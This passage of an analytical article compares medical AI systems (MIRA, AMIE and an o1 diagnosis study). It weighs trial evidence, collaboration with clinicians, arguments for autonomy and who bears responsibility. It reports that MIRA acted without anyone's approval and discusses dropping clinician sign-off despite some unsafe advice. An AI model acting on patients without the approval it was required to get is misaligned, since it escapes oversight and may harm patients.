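Miranda Gómez compared MIRA and AMIE with a third system, described in *Science* on 30 April 2026. The work first appeared as a 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Most of its experiments used written cases, but one used the records of real emergency patients, again from Beth Israel Deaconess.

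OpenAI's o1, the full version of the model that plans for MIRA, read patients' records as they stood at three points in their care and listed possible diagnoses. Two experienced physicians did the same, and two others scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. The published version of the study covers 76 patients. At triage, the earliest point, the model found the right diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55% and 50%, according to Xing in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. In the preprint, which had 79 cases, the gap was smaller at admission, when the model found the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and the physicians in 76% and 68%.

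The model gave second opinions that nobody used in treatment, and the researchers did not measure whether the opinions would have helped patients. Adam Rodman, a senior author on both this study and the AMIE clinic study, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That is a fair description of the records, but Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the press release went too far in claiming the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment immediately and who can go home, sometimes before they know the diagnosis.

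The team picked patients at random, which made the experiment harder in one respect than MIRA's test on eight chosen diseases with a clear diagnosis. However, o1 had the advantage of receiving information that staff had already collected, so it did not have to question anyone.

Miranda Gómez described the three systems as "three distinct generations of medical AI", in which AMIE consults like a doctor, the *Science* model reasons like one, and MIRA works like one in a hospital. Her description of their tasks is useful, but they are not generations, because all three run on models released in 2024 and differ mainly in what the researchers asked them to do.

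MIRA's records, AMIE's clinic patients and the *Science* cases all come from one Boston hospital and its clinic, which is a more serious limit. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a European health model, warned that success on Boston cases is little evidence of how well the systems would handle a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Faisal has an interest in that argument, but it is a good one because another hospital may have different patients, write its notes differently and offer different tests.

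### The trials that would settle more

Google has begun a larger study with Included Health, an American company that provides care online. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, when it still needed ethical approval. The study is designed to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare AI with standard practice. It had launched by 17 June, according to Schaekermann, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes it as ongoing.

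This trial should fix two weaknesses of the Boston study, its small size and its lack of a randomised comparison group. Online care also suits a system that can't physically examine patients. But the announcement doesn't specify a main outcome. If the trial measures only satisfaction or the quality of plans, it won't show whether patients recover better.

AMIE also has a video version that can interpret what it sees and hears and guide patients through a physical examination. This addresses the complaint that the *Nature* study was limited to text, but Google tested the video version with patient actors, so it adds no evidence from real patients.

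Topol proposes a more ambitious trial that would randomly assign patients to AI alone, clinicians alone, or both, and compare their outcomes. He doesn't expect it soon, because models are still improving quickly and such a large trial would be hard to fund and run.

The Kenyan results suggest how large such a trial would need to be. If one approach lowered treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the size of the Kenyan trial's central estimate, a trial would need roughly 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 33,000 for Topol's three groups. Differences between clinicians would raise that number. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference could take more than 100,000 patients.

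A trial of that size could take years, and the models in it might be obsolete by the end. Developers could update the AI during the trial, with a safety check before each change, so that the result would apply to a way of providing care rather than to one version of a model. Alternatively, researchers could start with a condition in which bad outcomes are common enough to measure in a smaller trial.

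### What the evidence says about working together

None of the studies with real patients or their records let an AI treat anyone on its own:

| Study | What the AI did | Effect on patients' health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE in Boston | Took a history and suggested diagnoses before a doctor's visit | No comparison group |
| AI Consult, 39,849 visits | Checked clinical officers' notes | No significant difference |
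| AI Consult, randomised trial | Checked clinical officers' notes | No significant difference |
| Emergency records in *Science* | Gave second opinions that nobody used | Not measured |

Miranda Gómez told the Science Media Centre that current evidence points towards collaboration between professionals and AI, not replacement. Collaboration may be the wisest policy, but the two *Nature* papers provide little support for it. Both compared an AI working alone with doctors working alone, and neither tested doctors who had the AI's help. The Kenyan trial tested collaboration and found no clear benefit to patients' health.

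Experiments on written cases give mixed results. In one that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues cite, physicians scored 34% on management questions without AI and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 42% alone. Xing suggested that the physicians might have been deferring to the AI. But on a set of diagnostic cases in the same preprint, physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 scored 92% alone, so physicians who simply deferred to it would have scored much higher.

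Collaboration has worked better in other tests. Liévin and colleagues cite a study in which AMIE helped general cardiologists with difficult specialist cases. The cardiologists' management improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. How much an AI helps doctors therefore seems to depend on the task and on whether they can tell good advice from bad.

### The case for more autonomy

The Kenyan trial also contains some of the best evidence for letting AI do more without a clinician's approval. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow the advice or not was justified in just 28% of cases. If the advice that clinicians reject is mostly good, requiring their approval could make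 care worse.

However, the experts rated 4% of the advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an AI acting alone would have carried it out. An officer may also have known something missing from the notes, such as that the patient could not afford a drug. These officers also had less training than physicians, who might have judged the alerts better. The figures are still a good reason to test human oversight instead of assuming it works.

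Autonomy also looks more attractive where there are few doctors. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. If a physician must approve every AI decision, the supply of physicians still limits how many patients can get care. Even an AI that is worse than a good doctor could help someone who would otherwise get no care.

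Google's public statements emphasise support for doctors. In its June announcement, the company suggests that AI could give physicians more time with patients, and Nature Asia describes AMIE as a step towards tools that assist them. But Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, write that AI agents may eventually make some clinical decisions autonomously. They want further studies under human supervision to identify which cases are suitable. This is reasonable, because an AI could be ready to do a narrow task on its own, such as adjusting a blood pressure drug, long before it could run an emergency department.

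### Who is responsible

Kather compares the technology to an aircraft's autopilot, with physicians keeping the final responsibility. This is how Kather wants hospitals to use it, but the MIRA study did not test that arrangement, because MIRA acted without anyone's approval.

Like a pilot using an autopilot, a doctor who has to approve an AI's orders can be responsible for them only with the time and information to notice when something goes wrong. If the doctor has ten seconds for each order, the hospital can blame the doctor for mistakes, but the patient has little protection. The Boston study avoided this problem by having a physician do nothing but supervise during each chat, so the AI saved no physician time at that stage.

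The surgeon who reviewed MIRA would welcome an AI's help with the paperwork for booking an operation, but objected to leaving it the decision to operate. In the referee comments published with the paper by Ferber and colleagues, the reviewer wrote that a surgeon must be personally convinced of that decision because the surgeon will carry it out. This argument is stronger for procedures than for routine blood tests, where no one risks performing the wrong operation and a mistake is usually easier to correct.

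To take responsibility, doctors also need to know something about how the system behaves. The physician among AMIE's referees told Liévin and colleagues, "I would not use or suggest implementation of such a tool without more transparency." The scenarios that Google agreed to release will let doctors inspect AMIE's performance on scripted cases, but a doctor responsible for real patients would also need to know how often it fails with similar patients.

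### What a trial cannot decide

Pope says that these systems are unlikely to replace doctors, and that many people will hold that AI cannot substitute for the "essential human aspects of care". Better trial results could make replacement seem more likely, but they would not necessarily change people's views about how patients should be cared for.

Patients in Boston often described AMIE as empathetic, and some found it less intimidating than a doctor. Most would use it again. But fewer than half felt sure that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy, and their ratings tended to be lower than those from actors in earlier studies. Simulations are a poor way to measure trust because actors have no real secrets to protect.

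These patients were also well enough to type at home a few days before an appointment. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, pointed out that emergency doctors have to comfort patients and families on what may be the worst day of their lives. A trial could measure whether an AI leaves them less frightened, but someone who believes patients and families should have a human with them could accept a favourable result and still oppose replacing the doctor.
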